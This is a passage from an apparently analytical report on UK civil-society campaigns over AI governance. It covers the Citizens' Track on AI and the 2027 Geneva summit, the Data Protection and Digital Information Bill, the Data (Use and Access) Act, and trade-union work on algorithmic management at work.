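The discussions around New Delhi led to a more ambitious plan, the Citizens' Track on AI, which would connect public deliberation around the world to international meetings. Davies has been its main author at Connected by Data. Cantwell-Corn was working largely with unions by then, so we shouldn't assume he agrees with the plan's position on summits.

In March 2026 Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation held a first workshop with the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry, titled *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to AI governance?* The ministry was a logical partner because Switzerland is hosting the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Geneva also hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and the coalition launched its white paper there that month.

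The paper's central proposal, as Davies summarises it in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, is for "docking points", places in an official process where leaders hear, consider and engage with the findings of public deliberations. If 40 towns held meetings on AI in schools, for example, summit organisers might set aside a session for ministers to go through the results. This would provide the kind of formal link that the People's Panel lacked at Bletchley. It would not oblige ministers to act, though, and a session where they listened and then did nothing would arguably still count as engagement.

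Davies (2026), in *Citizens' Track on AI Update*, quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument that building deliberation into the UN process now is easier than fixing it later. That seems right, since a process with established routines and a full agenda has little room for new participants.

The coalition hopes that hundreds of local meetings will feed into the next Global Dialogue. In *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (2026), Davies sets out three formats, and the People's Panel falls somewhere between the larger two.

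| Format | Time | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community conversation | 1.5 to 3 hours | Whoever comes | Informal questions and views |
| Community assembly | 4 to 16 hours | 15 to 50 people, invited for diversity | Structured record of individual and shared views |
| Citizens' assembly | 30 to 40 hours | 30 to 100 people, chosen by sortition | Report with recommendations |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Two-hour call and four days | 11 people, chosen by sortition | Seven recommendations |

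Davies tried out the shortest format on 1 September 2026 with 31 people at a Women's Institute meeting in the village of Randwick. They chose pictures that matched their feelings about AI, watched a demonstration, and discussed what gradual progress might look like in areas such as work and education. He had planned for them to vote on messages to decision-makers, but time ran out and he collected 15 handwritten cards.

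Davies admits that he tended to mention a fear and then a hope, so that people would not leave frightened. One participant told him that this made AI sound too positive. Others felt that the exercise on gradual progress pushed them to engage with AI when they might have preferred to reject it. Davies has thought about participation for years and still tilted the discussion without meaning to. Across hundreds of meetings with less experienced facilitators, it would be hard to separate communities' own views from those the sessions had encouraged.

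It is also hard to prove that a meeting took place. Davies had considered using photographs, but realised that they are weak evidence and that getting consent to share them isn't always easy. A company or campaign group would have a reason to organise meetings of sympathetic people if the results ever influenced a summit. The cheaper formats are vulnerable to this because they use open invitations. Sortition offers some protection but costs far more.

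The Track also lacked a dedicated budget when Connected by Data (2026) reported on it at the end of July. In September the Citizens' Track on AI website listed about 30 supporting organisations and named Connected by Data as the interim secretariat. Workshops that month in San Francisco, Washington and online were to prepare a toolkit for community assemblies. The coalition was to write the toolkit in October, according to CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*. Connected by Data plans to close in 2027, the year of the Geneva summit, so the Track needs a new host organisation as well as funding.

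### The 2027 meetings

The Swiss government has been fairly open to organised civil society. Two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate an invitation-only roundtable in April 2026 that included civil society groups, according to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). In July the minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss communications office BAKOM names civil society among the participants and invites it to consultations beforehand.

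BAKOM's announcement did not mention the Citizens' Track or any role for randomly chosen citizens. An invitation to civil society will mostly reach organisations with staff, travel budgets and a position to defend. These organisations may represent affected people well, but the People's Panel was an attempt to hear from people who were not sent by any organisation.

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced the initiative on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact is to cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This list does not specify whether the public or civil society would have a part in it. Outside groups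 could have a role in the independent checks, but governments could equally reserve them for their own institutes. Past G20 presidencies have run advisory groups for civil society and for trade unions, and Britain could do the same.

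## Campaigns on data protection law and AI at work

In 2023 Connected by Data put much of its effort into stopping the government from weakening data protection law. That law obliges companies to answer workers who invoke it, whereas nobody had to answer the Bletchley letter or the People's Panel.

### Article 22 and the plan to replace it

After Brexit, Britain kept its own version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the UK GDPR. Article 22 restricted automated decision-making by barring organisations from leaving a decision entirely to software if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, as a dismissal or a refused loan does. The exceptions were decisions that were necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

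The Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have allowed significant automated decisions by default. It first appeared in July 2022, stalled while the country changed prime minister twice, and came back in March 2023 largely unaltered. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* reports that some people called it the Data Protraction Bill. Clause 11 kept the general ban only for decisions that used especially sensitive data, such as data about health or political views. Organisations could automate other significant decisions as long as they told the people concerned, let them object and offered a human review.

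Suppose a firm receives 900 applications for warehouse jobs and wants software to reject 700 of them. Article 22 required the firm to qualify for an exception first, and relying on consent was doubtful because applicants could hardly refuse. The bill would let the firm reject them and deal with complaints afterwards. All 700 would have a right to human review, but only those who understood what had happened and had the energy to complain would benefit.

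Ministers denied that workers would lose anything. The BBC's *TUC: Government failing to protect workers from AI* reports that in April 2023 the government called the TUC's criticism "wrong" and said people could still ask for a human to review significant automated decisions. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, argued that the bill would make the rules easier for businesses to work with and give the public more certainty. In LabourList's *Labour must resist Tory deregulation of AI*, Tennison cited the government's own estimate that each business would gain only £82 a year.

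A better argument for reform is that firms could easily avoid Article 22, which applied only if no human took part. A group of UK-based Uber drivers won a case at the court of appeal in Amsterdam to find out how the company had made decisions about them. Uber still maintained that humans had reviewed those decisions, according to The Guardian's *Calls for stricter UK oversight of workplace AI* (2023). The bill would at least have required human involvement to be "meaningful". But the drivers had relied on the existing law to win, and the TUC (2023) cited their case as evidence of what workers stood to lose. Cansu Safak of Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers, said they had no other means of redress.

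### The objection reaches a committee

Connected by Data's most distinctive objection was that the safeguards covered data subjects but not other decision subjects, meaning other people affected by a decision. If software dismissed the Derby picker for missing her target, she could demand a review of the dismissal because it relied on her own pick rate, but she could not demand a review of the target.

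In written evidence dated 14 May 2023, Tennison gave further examples. In one, a recruitment agency uses a model that another company trained on volunteers' mental health data to screen out candidates who seem likely to take long absences. In another, a website raises its price for a shopper who blocks tracking, because similar anonymous shoppers have been willing to pay more. The shopper's case is the stronger argument for a new legal category. The job candidates are already data subjects, because the model uses their social media feeds, but they lack the stricter protection for health data. The shopper has no data rights over the price, although a court might not consider one higher price a significant decision.

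Tennison wanted Parliament to replace "data subject" with "decision subject" throughout the clause. She also asked it to keep a provision, which the bill would have deleted, requiring organisations to seek people's views, where appropriate, before using data in high-risk ways. She supported letting unions and consumer bodies complain without first finding an individual victim. These last two measures would have done more for collective governance than the new definition, which still gave each person a separate right.

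MPs soon took up the argument, though Connected by Data had only seven staff. Tennison gave oral evidence on 10 May, and her *DPDI Bill Committee Oral Evidence* (2023) describes stark disagreement about the bill among that day's witnesses. Six days later Carol Monaghan, a Scottish National Party MP, cited Connected by Data in the committee. Parts of her speech, as transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, match the group's written evidence almost word for word. Labour proposed a clause defining decision subjects, and its spokesperson credited Tennison's evidence (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

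None of this changed the bill. The minister, John Whittingdale, replied to Monaghan that the bill already required organisations to inform people about automated decisions. She did not press her amendment, which would have required organisations to notify only data subjects. Connected by Data counted ten Conservatives among the committee's 17 members, so Labour could not win a vote without some of them.

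### The workers' accounts

Cantwell-Corn's main role in the campaign was to find people the law affected. In February 2023 he was talking to trade unionists in universities, the creative industries and parcel logistics. He said a union contact had described stories from affected people as a "holy grail" that nobody had yet found. He worried that asking for these stories could be extractive, since people gave up time and a piece of their lives for perhaps one news item. He promised to make sure they got credit and opportunities in return.

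He collected three accounts of data and automated decisions at work. Tennison credits them with the group's first mentions in the national media, in the Guardian and on the BBC that April. In the BBC's report, a warehouse worker described carrying a device that recorded activity. The system flagged workers who took too many toilet breaks, and they had to explain themselves. In the Guardian, Cantwell-Corn said most people knew the GDPR only through annoying pop-ups, although it contained important protections at work. He called the government's AI white paper "a bunch of intentions with no firepower behind it".

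Tennison also credits him and two other colleagues with adding examples, plainer language and boldness to her LabourList article. The article includes Harold Wilson's warning against the "blind imposition of technological advance", which had appeared in Cantwell-Corn's notes two months earlier.

On 20 June 2023, Connected by Data and the TUC brought three workers to a House of Commons committee room to question MPs. Tennison and Mary Towers of the TUC chaired the event. In its account, Connected by Data names Cantwell-Corn only as a contact, so it is unclear how much of the organising he did.

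Garfield Hylton, who worked at Amazon's Coventry warehouse, described disciplinary action based on opaque and shifting targets. He said the system made no meaningful allowance for illness, injury or faults in the warehouse's processes. Luke Elgar of Royal Mail said managers tracked postal workers and dictated their walking speed, but he thought an agreement between union and employer could make the technology useful to everyone. Laurence Bouvard, a voice-over artist, said performers were already losing work to generative AI that developers had trained on their voices, often without telling or paying them.

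Hylton told the MPs that companies like Amazon had no reason to follow the white paper's principles unless they had legal force. Collins replied that new legislation might be necessary but that MPs should first ask whether existing law, including employment law, was enough. He conceded that technology companies don't do what politicians want unless the law requires it. Labour's Stephanie Peacock rejected a wait-and-see approach and complained that Collins and his colleagues had voted down amendments on transparency.

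These accounts are good evidence that such practices existed, but not of how common they were, because unions helped find the workers. Employers also disputed parts of them. Amazon said it based its targets on what employees had achieved, and Royal Mail's chief executive blamed rogue managers for misusing tracking data.

The accounts also did not match the bill well, because all three workers wanted something closer to bargaining than to data protection. Article 22 would not have helped Bouvard, whose complaint was about copyright. It may not have covered Elgar's case, because human managers were apparently using the tracking data. A right to review one decision would not have let Hylton negotiate the target.

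### What became law

The bill was still in the House of Lords when Rishi Sunak called the July 2024 election, and it fell when Parliament dissolved. Labour won and introduced its own Data (Use and Access) Bill in October.

Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, found that Labour had reused many of the old provisions, including those on automated decisions. Labour also kept a power for ministers to approve "recognised legitimate interests", purposes for which organisations can use data without weighing their interests against those of the people concerned. Big Brother Watch warned that a future minister could add workplace productivity to the list. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who led the bill through the Lords, had questioned the need for that power in March 2024, when Labour was in opposition.

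Connected by Data joined Liberty, Privacy International, Worker Info Exchange and others in opposing the clause on automated decisions. Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* warned that organisations would be able to use software alone to fire workers or calculate their wages.

One peer proposed a right to a free, personalised explanation in plain language, which might say what change in a person's data would have produced a better result. The peer also wanted human reviewers to have the training and authority to overturn the software's decisions. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* reports that the minister answered that the Information Commissioner would update the guidance on human review.

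The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025 without either amendment or any mention of decision subjects. Its provisions on automated decisions replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Employers can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that rely on especially sensitive data remain under tighter limits. Peers pushed harder on Bouvard's issue, voting repeatedly to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used, but the government agreed only to produce reports on the subject.

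So the campaign lost its main argument under both parties. Labour had been willing to write decision subjects into law in opposition, when it lacked the votes, but left them out once it had a large majority. This is fairly clear evidence that an opposition party's sympathy can have little effect on what it does in government, especially since Connected by Data had also advised people close to Labour on technology policy.

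### Putting the duty on employers

Cantwell-Corn recalls that he argued for working with unions when he joined, and that work overlapped with the data campaign, so the campaign's failure was not his only reason for turning to them. Research on British unions gives some support to that choice. Dencik et al. (2024), in *What do data rights do for workers?*, interviewed trade unions and found that data rights gave them some strategic gains, but that protecting workers also depended on the conditions that give workers power.

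On 18 April 2024 the TUC published a model law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. It wrote the bill with lawyers from Cloisters chambers and a Cambridge research centre, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024). Connected by Data was a special adviser. Speaking to Computer Weekly, Cantwell-Corn praised the bill for turning values into "actionable rights and responsibilities" (quoted in Connected by Data's *AI and Employment Bill*).

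The bill's main target was algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate work and to monitor, assess or discipline workers. Employers would have to assess a high-risk system's effects on workers before introducing it, consult workers and explain how the system affected their pay or prospects. A human would remain accountable for decisions on hiring, promotion and discipline, and workers would get access to the data workplace systems generated about them. *British unions want new law to stop firms from using AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that the TUC also wanted to stop employers from judging applicants by their facial expressions or tone of voice.

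This approach avoids the difficulty over data subjects. The Derby firm would owe its duties to the picker because she works there, regardless of whose data produced the target. It would also have to examine the target before imposing it, while it is still easy to change. But the bill had no government backing, as Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* points out, and in 2025 the TUC was still asking ministers to legislate for its provisions.

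Wales was more receptive. Its law already commits public bodies to social partnership, in which government, employers and unions work out policy together. Cantwell-Corn and Juan Grigera of King's College London supported Wales TUC's research into workers' experience of AI. Workers at its workshops described constant monitoring, deskilling and managers restructuring people out of their jobs. As part of a union reference group, Cantwell-Corn then contributed to guidance on using AI to manage public sector workers. The Welsh Government formally adopted the guidance in December 2024, according to Connected by Data's *Work*. This is probably the clearest official result of any campaign he took part in, although the guidance covers only public bodies and is weaker than a statute.

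Connected by Data and TUC Cymru (formerly Wales TUC) also produced a 12-page toolkit on public procurement. It gives officials and union representatives a method for involving workers throughout the purchase of an AI system. It makes sense to involve workers before the buyer signs the contract, when it has most power over the supplier.

### The TUC's innovation strategy

In his 2025 strategy paper for the TUC, Cantwell-Corn argues that workers should influence AI well before it reaches their workplace, starting with publicly funded research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funding agency, received £25 billion over three years. He wants the agency and similar bodies to be required to involve workers and unions when they plan, fund and evaluate technology that directly affects work.

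His model is the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which required a new directorate of the National Science Foundation to include workers' perspective through labour organisations. Its results included a five-year research partnership with the union federation AFL-CIO. He acknowledges that the second Trump administration has put these programmes under threat, which suggests that a legal mandate offers limited protection from a hostile government.

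On procurement, he wants public bodies to build AI systems themselves by default and to buy only where they lack the capacity. When they do buy, he wants them to pool their purchasing power so that individual schools don't have to negotiate with technology companies alone. Workers would take part throughout, from defining the problem to deploying the system.

He would also give regulators new responsibilities. The competition regulator would consider how powerful technology firms affect employment as well as consumers. The Information Commissioner would help unions obtain data on behalf of many workers, for example to find out how a delivery platform sets pay. This revives part of what Connected by Data had sought in the 2023 bill. He also wants workers and unions to inform the AI Security Institute's research where it concerns them or economic disruption, but he does not ask for a say over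 its tests of dangerous capabilities.

To show public support, the paper uses the TUC's online Survation poll. Only a quarter of voters thought investors' priorities should primarily drive AI innovation. A majority supported input from "workers, unions, and the public", rising to 65 per cent among Labour voters. The wording makes this result hard to interpret, because someone who wanted the public involved but distrusted unions could still agree.

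Half of voters said they would trust AI in public services more if workers were actively involved, as did 72 per cent of Black voters. Unless Survation interviewed extra Black respondents, the poll probably included around 100, which would give the 72 per cent figure a margin of error of about nine points either way.

### Whom unions represent and what consultation costs

The TUC's affiliates have over 5 million members in a national workforce of about 34 million. Even a prominent union may represent only a minority of workers. At the Coventry warehouse where Hylton worked, fewer than a quarter of the 1,400 staff belonged to the union during the 2023 strikes, according to Huck's *Amazon's surveillance culture is 'breaking' its workers*. Amazon refused to recognise the union, which narrowly lost a ballot to force recognition in July 2024.

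Cantwell-Corn proposes extending bargaining, including through agreements that cover whole sectors. Unions with statutory recognition can currently bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and he wants to add new technology. Without that change, a union in Derby might win recognition and still be unable to make the firm discuss the target. The duties in the model bill would also protect non-members. None of this would give people outside the workforce a say, however. Teachers' unions may know a great deal about what pupils need, but teachers' and pupils' interests would conflict over a tool that helped pupils and threatened teaching jobs.

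Employers may object that consultation slows adoption, and many think decisions about technology belong to managers alone. The Legal Aid Agency case partly answers the objection about delay. The system had an error rate of 19 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for case workers, so automation would add 1,600 mistakes in every 10,000 claims. Correcting them at an hour each would take one person roughly a year, not counting the cost of overpayments. Asking the case workers first might well have been quicker. But this is one failure, which Connected by Data itself documented, and we can't be sure that earlier consultation would have caught it.

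Cantwell-Corn also points out that France and Germany have far more workers under collective agreements than Britain, and higher productivity and investment. The countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that widespread bargaining is compatible with a productive economy.

Consultation will sometimes cause delay because workers want delay. In the first half of 2025, Connected by Data worked with the Communication Workers Union, whose members at BT faced plans to cut jobs through AI. A union in that position has good reason to delay the introduction of even a system that works perfectly. The dispute is then about who loses out from the change, and more efficient consultation won't settle it.

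### Union work in 2026

A union also needs people who understand the technology well enough to negotiate over it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, Connected by Data and the TUC ran a programme to build that knowledge in nine education unions. Connected by Data reports that several unions created dedicated AI lead roles and that all nine had substantial work under way by the end. The organisers found that concentrating on collective bargaining built momentum faster, while covering more subjects helped unions develop a fuller approach. These findings describe changes inside unions, not yet in schools.

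Ten education unions also issued a joint statement during the programme. They accepted that AI could complement teaching but wanted educators involved at every stage, from national policy to the evaluation of tools in use. The unions used the statement in their responses to government consultations.

The TUC, where Cantwell-Corn still worked part time, held a forum on 11 March 2026 for union representatives and officers to share experience of bargaining over AI. It was also lobbying the government on workplace surveillance and job disruption. Early that year, the TUC told newsletter readers there was not yet evidence of widespread job losses from AI, but that the government could start planning without waiting for such losses.
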